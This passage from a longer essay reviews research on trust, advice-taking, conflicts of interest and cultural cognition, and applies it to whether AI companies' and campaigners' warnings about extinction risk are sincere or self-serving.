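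In the first experiment, with 323 people and four stories, participants tended to expect the character to act on the motive they considered worse. Walmsley and O'Madagain then registered a plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 967 people, using the original four stories and eight new ones. They did not find the effect overall, though it appeared among the 332 people who read one of the original stories and not among the 635 who read a new one.

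Walmsley and O'Madagain argue that the new stories hid the bias. Participants had rated the good motives in those stories as more extreme than the bad ones (7.4 points from neutral versus 5.6), and people generally expect others to act on their more extreme motives. But the analysis was designed to allow for how extreme each motive was, so a general tendency to expect the worst should have appeared anyway. The researchers also excluded 41% of the responses, mostly because people failed attention checks or took the test more than once, and they acknowledge that this raises doubts about the data. The bias may exist, but these experiments do not establish it beyond four stories.

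In all twelve stories, participants also expected the characters to behave worse than they said they themselves would. They may have thought too badly of the characters or too well of themselves, and nobody can settle which, because there is no fact about what an imaginary politician would do.

In *“Naive cynicism” in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, Kruger and Gilovich (1999) asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for good and bad things they had done together, and to predict how the others would divide it. On average, participants expected more self-serving answers than the others gave. Spouses, for example, overestimated how much credit their partners would claim for successes such as resolving a quarrel.

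Interests can affect judgement even when listeners show naive cynicism. In the lawsuit experiments, people's roles affected what they sincerely predicted, so a listener can be right that a speaker's interest has affected her judgement and still overestimate by how much. The darts players and spouses had little money at stake, so those experiments do not show how inaccurate cynicism would be about a company with billions of dollars at stake.

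### How an accusation changes belief

People can attack a researcher's motives without understanding the research. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared such attacks with criticism of the research itself. Participants read unfamiliar scientific claims, most of them about medicine, and rated each on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some participants also read that the study had no control group. Others read that the scientist had been a paid consultant for the manufacturer for more than eight years, or read a different attack. The table shows how much support for a claim fell, on average, after each kind of attack.

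| Attack | 439 students | 199 adults |
|---|---|---|
| The research has a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in earlier research | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist has a financial interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues think the scientist is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

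The conflict of interest moderately lowered support, by 0.41 standard deviations among students and 0.58 among the other adults. This effect did not differ reliably from that of a flaw in the research in either group. The last two attacks had no statistically reliable effect.

People may have been right to react to the payment as strongly as to the missing control group. If either one makes a study nearly worthless as evidence, a reader who learns of it should return to roughly what he believed before seeing the study. Barnes and colleagues did not calculate how far participants should have moved, so their experiments cannot show that anyone overreacted. Ignoring the scientist's reputation for sloppy work is harder to defend. Participants seem to have cared a great deal about a scientist's honesty and hardly at all about his competence. Someone who warns about a new technology may be more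 likely to be mistaken than lying, and a listener who looks only for dishonesty will miss the mistake.

Campaigners already use this attack. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say conflicts of interest are rife in medical research.

People seem to react less to a conflict of interest when nobody points it out. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed Australians short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. In half of the articles, the critic had something to gain. For example, a critic of a medical finding worked for a company that made weight-loss pills. This slightly changed the judgements of 105 students and hardly changed those of two other groups, of 110 and 105 people. Participants paid more attention to whether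 the critic worked in the relevant field.

In the earlier American experiments, a separate sentence accused the scientist who made the claim. Here the interest belonged to the critic and was mentioned only in passing, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. They do suggest that people following a public argument may discount whichever side is accused more forcefully, and overlook an equally strong interest on the other side because it appears only in a job title.

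### Speaking against one's own interest

A statement that harms the speaker can be unusually persuasive. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues in which a criminal argued for stronger law enforcement. He was very persuasive, presumably because people could not see what he had to gain.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied the reasons for this in 1978. Wood (1978) describes the experiment in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its methods drastically, at some financial risk, or gradually, at the risk of ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. The researchers varied whether he had past ties to industry or to environmental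 groups, and whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and people in the tourist trade.

The experiment distinguished two kinds of bias. A speaker has a reporting bias if something discourages him from saying what he thinks, such as an audience he wants to please. He has a knowledge bias if he says what he thinks but has a one-sided view of the facts. Participants thought the lawyer was insincere when he told an audience what it wanted to hear. When the speech fitted his background, they thought he was sincere but mistrusted his view of the facts. In both cases, he was less persuasive than when he defied expectations.

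The distinction helps listeners judge warnings about AI. An executive addressing investors may have a reporting bias. A researcher who has spent ten years among people who fear AI may have a knowledge bias, even if she is sincere. Evidence of sincerity, such as Coxon's assurance that the people building AI really do fear it, addresses only the suspicion that they are lying. A listener still needs to know whether they have seen the evidence against their view.

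Wood also mentions a 1968 experiment in which a speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. Listeners may therefore reward surprising speakers more than they punish predictable ones. That is sensible if they allowed for ordinary self-interest before the speech began.

American politics provides a more recent example. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) tested corrections from different partisan sources, including Republicans who spoke against their party's interest. In the newspaper article *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, Benegal (2018) wrote that Republicans who defend the scientific consensus persuade more Americans than Democrats or scientists do. He suggested this may be because the stance is rare and can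 hurt them politically. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, called for action on climate change and then lost his party's primary in 2010.

However, Republican listeners may simply trust a fellow Republican more, whether or not he loses anything by speaking. Benegal also notes that breaking with the party can attract attention, which many politicians want. A listener who gives someone credit for a sacrifice should check what that person gained in return. An engineer who resigns and denounces her employer loses a salary, but she may gain a book contract, a new job or the admiration of people whose opinion she values.

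### Whether AI companies' warnings are marketing

AI companies have been accused for years of using warnings of extinction as advertising. The strongest version of this charge allows that the warnings may be sincere. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that they can be both alarmist and good for business. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, he notes. Investors will pay such prices only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and one that could wipe out humanity could presumably also do routine office work. He adds that investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI since March 2023, even though public figures called that month for a moratorium on more powerful systems.

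A second version of the charge is that the companies want to bend regulation to their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United States Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. Later that year, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available software. Large companies have an incentive to support licensing because they can afford it more easily than small competitors. If a licence costs $20 million a year, it takes a thousandth of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million.

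Critics also ask why a company that warns that its product could kill everyone keeps making it. The usual answer is that less careful rivals would build it anyway. This may be true, but it is also convenient, since the company can still profit from the product it warns about.

The best case against the charge that warnings about AI are a sales pitch starts with companies' own advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. They promote using AI to organise book clubs and write children's fan letters. If extinction were a good sales pitch, we would expect at least a few to hint at it. Serazio could reply that the warnings are meant for investors rather than customers. But a company could impress investors by saying its technology will cure cancer, which implies as much power and is far less likely to make anyone want to ban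 it.

The warnings also have drawbacks for the company that issues them. AI is already "deeply unpopular", according to Serazio, who cites a Pew Research Center survey. A company that calls its own product a threat to humanity gives its opponents something to quote. It helps legislators who want to restrict the product, and after an accident it would help lawyers prove that the company knew of the danger. It may also lose employees who take the warning seriously. Nobody has weighed these drawbacks against the benefits, so neither side can show that the warnings are profitable overall.

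The charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals better than others. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill aimed mainly at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have applied to the largest companies and spared most start-ups, so it could hardly have protected the large companies from the start-ups. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition counts against the idea that it wanted any regulation it could get, though a cynic could still say it wanted only rules that would hurt its rivals.

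People who made the same request in 2023 had different interests. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those who signed the open letter calling for a moratorium. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, the same month the letter came out, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. That is a reasonable ground for giving his signature less weight, but it does not apply to Wozniak, who had no such company.

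Serazio writes that the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". This claim is about their effect, and a warning can increase sales without being made for that purpose. Umbrella makers benefit from forecasts of rain, but that is no reason to doubt the forecast unless they influence it. To use the effect on sales as a reason to doubt the warnings, a critic has to show that the companies would warn as often if they thought their technology was harmless. Commercial interest could also affect the warnings indirectly. People who expect AI to be immensely powerful are more likely to found or join AI companies, so the staff may be sincere but unrepresentative of people who understand the technology.

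Critics make the same charge against everyone else in the argument. Campaigners need donations and sell books about the danger. Companies that deny the danger avoid regulation and keep their customers calm. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman and other executives of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta was giving away its models at the time, and such rules might have stopped it. Even Serazio mentions his own recent book in his article. Because people on every side can be accused of having a motive, the accusation doesn't help to tell them apart unless someone shows how strong the motive is and in which direction it would bias them.

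A listener who concludes that AI companies would say whatever was good for business should ignore their reassurances as well as their warnings, and form an opinion from other sources. But distrusting the warnings does not make them evidence that AI is safe.

### What polls say about trust in AI companies

Pollsters have asked Americans whether they trust companies with AI more often than why they think those companies warn about it. A 2023 survey by Bentley University and Gallup found that 79% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Distrust fell somewhat in later rounds but remained the majority view.

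Distrust of AI companies could make people either more or less worried when those companies warn of a danger. Someone who thinks the companies will do anything for money may dismiss the warning as advertising, while another person who shares that view may take it as an admission, reasoning that a greedy company would hide the danger if it could. A poll on trust would not distinguish between these two people.

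To measure suspicion of the warnings, pollsters would need to ask about motives directly. They could ask half the respondents why a company might say that its AI could end humanity, and the other half why it might say that its AI was safe. If most people in both halves answered "to make money", they would be suspicious of companies in general. If far more people gave that answer about the warning, respondents would be holding warnings to a stricter standard than reassurances. That could be unfair, or it could reflect a belief that warnings are better advertising.

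### Four questions about a speaker

A listener who suspects a speaker's motives can ask four questions:

1. Would she say it if it were false?
2. What did it cost her to say it?
3. Did she say it before she had the interest?
4. Do people without the interest agree?

He needs an answer to the first question but can rarely observe it directly. The other three provide evidence about it, though they cannot rule out an honest mistake. People seldom say something they do not believe when they stand to lose a lot by saying it. An interest cannot have caused an opinion that the person already held, and if people without the interest hold the same opinion, the interest is not needed to explain it.

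Altman is a useful executive for testing these questions because he stated his view before he had an AI company. In February 2015, while running the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI that December, only ten months later, and as an investor in technology companies he was not a complete outsider. But he had no AI product to sell when he wrote the post, so a wish to sell OpenAI's products cannot explain how he came to hold the view.

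A chief executive's later warnings are weaker evidence that he is worried than his earlier ones. He might well repeat them even if he had privately stopped worrying, since a retraction would be embarrassing and the warnings make his company look powerful and responsible. He also gives up little by making a speech if the company's plans stay the same. A company that delays or stops developing a product because of a danger gives up money, so its decision deserves more weight than anything its chief executive says.

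Some people without Altman's vested interest agree with him. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Bengio has said that pride gave him reasons to believe the opposite. A listener who is unsure about Altman's sincerity can disregard his warning and lose very little, because these people provide better evidence for the same claim.

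Yudkowsky has one of the longest records of any AI campaigner. In 2000 he co-founded the institute that became MIRI, hoping to soon build a machine more intelligent than people. Within a few years, he had concluded that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. Changing his mind meant giving up his own plan, and warnings about AI had hardly any audience then, so both the sacrifice and the timing suggest that he was sincere.

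Yudkowsky now has an interest in continuing to give the warning. He has given it for more than twenty years, and his reputation, his institute and many of his friendships depend on it. In 2025, he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. He would probably still be giving the warning if the danger were much smaller than he thinks, because anyone would need overwhelming evidence to give up so much. This is a reason to suspect a knowledge bias rather than lying, and his early change of mind suggests that he means what he says.

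Listeners may struggle to find anyone who understands a technology but has no stake in it, because people who study something for years usually come to depend on it for their job or reputation. Listeners can instead look for people whose interests conflict. If a company's sales director and a campaigner who wants to close the company give the same account of an accident, neither one's interests can explain their agreement.

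## Deciding how much weight a stranger's word deserves

A listener who has no reason to suspect a speaker's motives still has to decide how far to move towards her opinion, and this is harder if he does not know her. Psychologists measure the movement as the weight on advice, the share of the distance between one's own estimate and an adviser's that one moves after hearing the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

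A weight of 0 means the listener ignored the adviser, 1 means he adopted her figure, and 0.5 means he moved halfway from his own figure to hers.

Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that some technology will cause a catastrophe. A stranger who has studied it says 20%, and you move to 5%. You have moved 4 of the 19 percentage points between the two estimates, which gives the stranger's estimate a weight of about 21% and makes you look rather stubborn.

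You look more generous when the change is measured in odds. You started at 1 to 99, and the stranger's odds of 1 to 4 are nearly 25 times as high. Moving to 1 to 19 multiplied your odds by about 5.2, and multiplying them by nearly that much again would bring you to her figure. On the log-odds scale, which turns multiplication into addition, you moved 1.65 of the 3.21 units between you, giving her opinion a weight of about 51%. Whether you discounted her opinion therefore depends on the scale.

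The scale also matters when someone gives both opinions equal weight. The average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, but averaging the log-odds gives only about 4.8%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the danger is above 8%, it is justified under the first average but not the second.

Which average is better depends on why the two of you disagree. If you think one of you is right and the other has made a mistake, but you have no idea which, you should say 10.5%, the simple average. If you each have evidence that the other lacks, you should combine the evidence. Suppose you both began at 5%, then you read something reassuring and moved to 1%, while she read something alarming and moved to 20%. Multiplying the original odds by both likelihood ratios gives about 4.6%, close to the log-odds average. But if you both began at 1% and only she has learned more since, she already has all your evidence,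 so you should adopt her 20% if you trust her judgement.

When probabilities are small, the most alarmed person largely determines the ordinary average, while anyone who claims to be nearly certain of safety has great influence on the log-odds average. If you had started at 0.001% instead of 1%, the ordinary average would still be about 10%, but the log-odds average would fall to about 0.16%. A listener should choose a method before seeing which one gives the answer he likes.

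### How far people move towards advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, reported that people give less weight to an adviser's opinion than to their own. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how much this reduces their accuracy. In his first experiment, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They later saw each question again with another student's estimate, and could revise their answers to earn a bonus for accuracy.

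One sample question was when the Suez Canal opened. A student who had answered 1905 might see that an adviser had answered 1830. If he changed his answer to 1880, he would have moved 25 of the 75 years toward the adviser's answer, giving it a weight of 0.33. The canal opened in 1869, so the best weight would have been 0.48, which would have brought him to the correct year.

The students gave their advisers an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5, even though the advisers were other students who knew about as much as they did. The weight also varied widely from one question to the next. It was about 0.3 or less in 58% of cases and about 0.7 or more in 22%, so people often came close to choosing one of the two figures instead of combining them.

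Later experiments have found somewhat higher weights. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 39%. That may be too high, because studies that found little movement seem less likely to have been published, and because researchers usually record a weight of zero when someone moves away from the advice. Someone who became less worried after hearing a warning would count as having ignored it.

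What people knew about an adviser had the largest effect on how much weight they gave the advice. On average, people gave 48% weight to advisers whose descriptions suggested good advice, such as experts, 37% to those with neutral descriptions, and 32% to those whose descriptions suggested poor advice. The last two figures did not reliably differ, so people treated an adviser they knew nothing about much like a bad one. Age, sex and living in an individualistic country made no detectable difference.

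Advice also tends to have less influence when it is far from the listener's own opinion. In Yaniv's second experiment, the better-informed half of the students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. The less-informed half showed no such decline. Yaniv took the idea from research on persuasion, in which people who thought they needed seven or eight hours of sleep changed their opinion proportionally less when a message recommended a more extreme figure.

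A stranger who warns of extinction usually estimates the risk very differently from her listener, so the listener may give her word little weight. That can be fair, since a large gap between two estimates is some evidence that at least one of them is mistaken, but the gap alone doesn't show which.

### When discounting is reasonable

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A student who said 1905 may remember why, perhaps from an old photograph of the canal, but he isn't told why the adviser said 1830. Students who knew less about history gave more weight to advice, which fits this explanation, since they presumably had fewer reasons of their own to recall. *Seeking advice* describes the same imbalance of information.

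Knowing your own reasons does not make them better than the reasons you cannot see. How much weight a stranger deserves depends mainly on how large her errors tend to be compared with yours. If your errors are independent and neither of you tends to err in one direction, the weight that gives the most accurate result is:

best weight on advice = 1 ÷ (1 + k²)

Here *k* is her typical error divided by yours. If you are equally accurate, *k* is 1 and the best weight is 50%. If her errors are one and a half times as large as yours, the best weight is about 31%. The average weight of 39% would be right for advisers whose errors were about 25% larger than the listener's. It is a mistake to give an equally accurate adviser less than 50%, but a listener who knows the subject better than she does should give her opinion less weight than that.

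Even an adviser who is less accurate than you can help. Under the same assumptions, averaging her estimate with yours beats ignoring her as long as her typical error is less than about 1.7 times yours, because the two errors partly cancel out. An expert whose errors are smaller than yours should get much more than half the weight. *Context of advice* makes this point about experiments with expert advisers, where even weighting both opinions equally discounts the expert's advice.

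In Yaniv's study, students gained more accuracy from hearing advice than they lost by giving it too little weight. The advice reduced their average error from about 56 years to 45, although they gave it a weight of only 0.27. The best weight, worked out from the true dates, averaged 0.44. Adding the difference to the students' weights would have reduced the remaining error by only another 3 to 6%, too little to be statistically reliable.

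This is less comforting for someone who hears a warning, because underrating a catastrophe may do far more harm than overrating it, whereas misdating the Suez Canal by ten years is equally bad in either direction. A small discount can also change the listener's decision if it keeps his estimate just below the level at which he would act.

On the other hand, the students had no reason to fear that an adviser was lying to them. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, part of a doctoral thesis, argues that people bring habits into the laboratory from a world where trusting too much can have very bad results. Being wary of advice might cost them a little money in the experiment, but the same habit could protect them from a swindler in ordinary life.

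### Epistemic vigilance

In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that people have a set of mental abilities for avoiding misinformation, which they called epistemic vigilance. People learn much of what they know from others, who can be mistaken or can gain by misleading them. Speakers could exploit listeners who believed everything, but listeners would lose most of the benefit of language if they believed nothing.

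Sperber and colleagues distinguished between vigilance towards the source and vigilance towards the content. A listener judges a source by whether she is competent and wishes him well, and the content by whether it fits what he already believes. When a trusted person says something unbelievable, the listener has to revise either the belief or the trust. On this account, Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* explains discounting other people's word as a defence, since their minds may not work for your benefit as your own does.

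Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, went further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are not gullible and that they err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. He wrote that propaganda and advertising persuade fewer people than is commonly thought, and that most false beliefs that spread either fit what people already think or have little effect on how they behave.

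The advice experiments support Mercier on average, since people generally shifted too little toward the advice. But they also contain evidence against him. Participants gave about a third of the weight to advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, and Bailey and colleagues warn that people can rely too much on a bad adviser they believe to be good. When the researchers considered several influences together, how good the adviser seemed predicted how much weight people gave the advice, but actual accuracy did not.

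Argument can reduce some of the defence's drawbacks, because a listener who distrusts a speaker can still examine her reasons. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved a difficult logic puzzle, compared with 75% of groups who could discuss it. But anyone who hears the right answer to a logic puzzle can check it, whereas a group discussing the end of humanity can't check its conclusion that way and may be persuaded by whoever talks best.

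### Friends, strangers and people like oneself

Experiments provide little evidence on whether people discount advice from strangers more than advice from friends, because they seldom include a friend for comparison. Bailey and colleagues note that studies of advice rarely measure whether the adviser is likeable, trustworthy or similar to the listener. In 111 of their 129 datasets, people received the advice through a computer, usually from someone anonymous.

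A listener knows how often a friend has been right, and the friend probably wishes him well, but she may have learned what she knows from the same people as he did. If two people are equally accurate, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by about 29% when their errors are independent, but by only about 5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which means that they mostly go wrong together. A stranger as accurate as the friend may therefore be more useful, though the friend's agreement will probably feel more reassuring.

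Shared politics can distort this judgement. In a 2019 experiment by Joseph Marks, Tali Sharot and colleagues, participants learned other people's political opinions and how well those people sorted shapes into categories. Participants could then earn money by sorting shapes themselves, with help from these people. They overrated the ability of those who shared their politics, and so chose to hear from them. Participants were also more influenced by these like-minded people, even when they had good reason not to be. Political opinions are irrelevant to sorting shapes, so this is better evidence of bias than an experiment in which the adviser speaks about politics.

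*Trust is a two way street* proposes that an adviser is more persuasive when she shows trust in her listeners, although her trust usually has nothing to do with whether she is right. A scientist who talks down to the public may therefore lose influence even though she is no less likely to be right.

### Who counts as an expert

Dan Kahan, who objected to circular charges of motivated reasoning, is best known for the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to judge risks, and decide who is an expert on them, in line with their group's values. His team places people on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to concern for the community. Hierarchical individualists are supposed to doubt warnings about industry because such warnings threaten people in authority and invite restrictions on markets. Egalitarian communitarians are supposed to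 believe them because they already associate industry with inequality and selfishness.

Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested the part about experts in a study published in 2011. *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that they surveyed 1,500 American adults. The university press release *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010) describes the task. Participants imagined that a friend wanted to know whether a book's author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The author had a doctorate in a relevant field, a post at a major university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied whether the author described a risk as high or low.

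When the author said that the risk from climate change was high, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When he said that the evidence was unsettled, hierarchical individualists were more willing to accept him than egalitarian communitarians were. His qualifications were the same in both versions. People with different values also disagreed in their judgements of the experts the study presented on nuclear waste and the carrying of concealed handguns.

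The gap is large, but part of it could be fair. Suppose a listener thinks it 90% likely that a risk is low and 80% likely that an author is a real expert. He assumes that real experts are right about such risks 90% of the time and that impostors are right half the time. By Bayes' rule, his confidence that the author is an expert should rise from 80% to about 87% if the author says the risk is low, and fall to about 59% if the author says it is high. A survey that asked only whether the author is an expert, yes or no, could show a much larger gap, because many listeners might need a level of confidence somewhere between 59% and 87% to answer yes.

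The same rule also requires the listener to raise his estimate of the probability that the risk is high, from 10% to about 34%, after the author says that it is. A fair listener therefore trusts the author less and worries more. If he lowers his trust but keeps the same estimate of the risk, he has used his opinion to dismiss the evidence against it. Kahan and his co-authors did not measure these starting beliefs or the later estimates of risk, so we can't tell from their experiment how many participants made this mistake.

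Someone who stops regarding authors as experts when they disagree with him makes a further mistake if he then counts the experts who remain. They will agree with him, so he may sincerely say that his view is the scientific consensus. Critics also say the theory seems to predict that telling people about a scientific consensus will divide them further, and that experiments on climate change have mostly failed to find this.

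### The nanotechnology experiment

Climate change was already a partisan subject, so participants had opinions to defend. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) also studied a less familiar subject in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveying 1,862 Americans about nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules. Over 80% had heard little or nothing about it.

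About 1,500 participants read only a neutral definition. About 350 others also read two short paragraphs, in random order. One listed possible benefits, such as stronger materials, faster computers and better treatments for disease. The other listed possible risks, such as invisible devices that could threaten privacy, and harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated whether the risks or the benefits were greater on a four-point scale, with higher scores more favourable.

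| Group | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The overall average hardly differed because the groups differed in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues concluded that the same balanced information had divided people by their values. They contrasted this with the hope that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned more about it. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), calls this the familiarity hypothesis.

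That hope came from polls. Among participants who read only the definition, 81% of those who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits were greater than its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But those who knew about it were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, and learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have reduced those worries. More probably, people who worry less about technology in general, many of them individualists, were more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

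The experiment's results are modest, though it is often cited as proof that information polarises people. The differences of 0.16 are about a twentieth of the range of the 1-to-4 scale. After reading the paragraphs, the two most opposed types in the theory, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, were only 0.24 points apart. If the four groups were equal in size, fewer than 90 people in each had read the paragraphs, and the margin of error on each average would have been about 0.2 points. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction, and even then the divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the looser 10% level. Most of the division was between individualists and communitarians.

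The researchers compared different people, so we don't know whether anyone changed their mind or how any individual weighed the two paragraphs. They had a good reason for this design, since people who answer the same question twice may shift their answers to look open-minded. Communitarians may have paid more attention to the risks, or they may have believed the same facts but cared more about a threat to privacy. The researchers asked only whether the risks outweighed the benefits, which combines a judgement of fact with a judgement of what matters.

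*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2008) describes a second experiment, which attributed arguments about nanotechnology to advocates with different apparent values. Listeners tended to find an advocate more credible when he seemed to share their values. This suggests that a warning about a new technology could become partisan simply because the first people to give it all seem to belong to one side. A sceptic can check himself by looking for someone who shares his values, has examined the danger and is worried about it.

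### How trust is lost

People may also lose trust in a source faster than they gain it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that a single event can destroy trust that took years to build. He asked 103 students to rate how much each of 45 imaginary news items would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. The students generally rated bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, as having a much stronger effect than good news, such as a year without reported problems. One of the few good items they rated as having a strong effect was that local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to close the plant. In experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger, advisers' reputations also seemed easier to lose than to gain.

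Giving bad news more weight than good news need not be a bias, because bad news often carries more information. Suppose honest managers have a 1% chance of being caught in a cover-up in any year, and dishonest managers a 20% chance. Discovering one cover-up multiplies the odds that a manager is dishonest by 20. A year without one reduces those odds by only about a fifth, so it would take about 14 clean years to bring them back to where they started. Slovic's students may have sensed this difference. His list also did not pair each bad event with an equally informative good one, so it could not show that the students gave too much weight to the bad events.

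Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested Slovic's claim in 2004 with a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again affected trust more than good news on average. But people who clearly supported or opposed the food mostly interpreted the news to fit their existing views. Many more people in Britain opposed it than supported it. Among those with intermediate views, bad news still had the stronger effect. Slovic's asymmetry therefore seems to hold for people who have not made up their minds, while committed people keep or withdraw their trust partly according to their side.

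Because of this asymmetry, a discovered cover-up may make people distrust a company's reassurances about its technology for years, and an exposed exaggeration may make them distrust a campaigner's warnings for just as long. A listener who forgives only one of these should be able to explain why the one they don't forgive is stronger evidence of dishonesty.

Trust in scientists is higher than talk of a crisis suggests. In 2025, Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and more than 200 colleagues published a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average fell below the midpoint. People thought better of scientists' competence than of their character. Of those surveyed, 78% considered most scientists qualified to do important research, 57% considered most of them honest, and 42% thought scientists paid attention to other people's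 views.

The survey's questions were about scientists in general, not about a particular stranger with an alarming message. The hierarchical individualists in Kahan's study might have told a pollster that they trusted scientists, and then denied that the author they were judging was a scientist. Someone who rejects a scientist's warning is therefore not necessarily hostile to science.

### Checking an expert you do not know

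A listener can learn something about a stranger's accuracy from her track record. Suppose she gave each of twenty events a 20% chance, and four of them happened. This record is about 16 times more likely if the events she rates at 20% really happen 20% of the time than if they happen only 5% of the time. Nobody has such a record for human extinction. But someone who has warned about a technology for years has usually also predicted what it would be able to do and by when, and the listener can check those predictions. He should look for a complete list, because her admirers will remember the successes and her critics will remember the failures.

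If she has no record, he can ask for her reasons. This addresses the imbalance Yaniv described, in which a listener knows why he believes something but not why the stranger disagrees. Even if he can't follow the whole argument, he can check one step, such as whether a cited experiment found what she says it found. If she misreported it, he has reason to doubt her account of the other sources. He can also ask what evidence would lower her estimate, and compare her answer with what he would accept as evidence against his own estimate.

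Finally, he needs to know whether she reached her figure independently, since a repeated opinion adds little evidence. People are not good at allowing for this. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) studied how people decide whom to trust when nobody tells them who was right. They can use their own confidence as a guide, trusting advisers who agree with them when they feel sure. This works fairly well if everyone's errors are independent, but if the errors are correlated, it leads people to trust advisers who share their mistakes.

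People also tend to give too little weight to the opinions of several independent strangers. Yaniv and Maxim Milyavsky found in 2007 that participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they saw two, four or eight. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people who saw a small set of opinions once, without learning who was right, discounted an extreme one. That protects them from cranks, but if the warning were about a dam, it would also make them discount the only adviser who had inspected it. Before dismissing an extreme opinion, the listener should find out whether the person who holds it knows something the others do not, and whether the others reached their opinions separately.

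## Reading disagreement among experts

When experts contradict each other, checking them one at a time is not enough. Some people who have studied AI for years think there is about a 20% chance that it will destroy humanity this century, while others who know the same arguments put the chance at about 0.1%. Fair reasoners with different priors can disagree, so even a gap this wide does not show that either group is biased. It also does not show that the truth lies in the middle, or that nobody knows anything and listeners may ignore the warning.

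Disagreement among experts makes near-certainty hard to justify. Suppose a listener thinks one of the two groups has the right figure but is unsure which. He can put the danger below 1% only if he is more than 95% sure that the sceptics are right, and above 15% only if he is about 75% sure that the worried group is right. He should find out why the groups disagree before committing to either view.

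### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting a year or two ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, team discussions and cash prizes were supposed to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and bring the two groups together.

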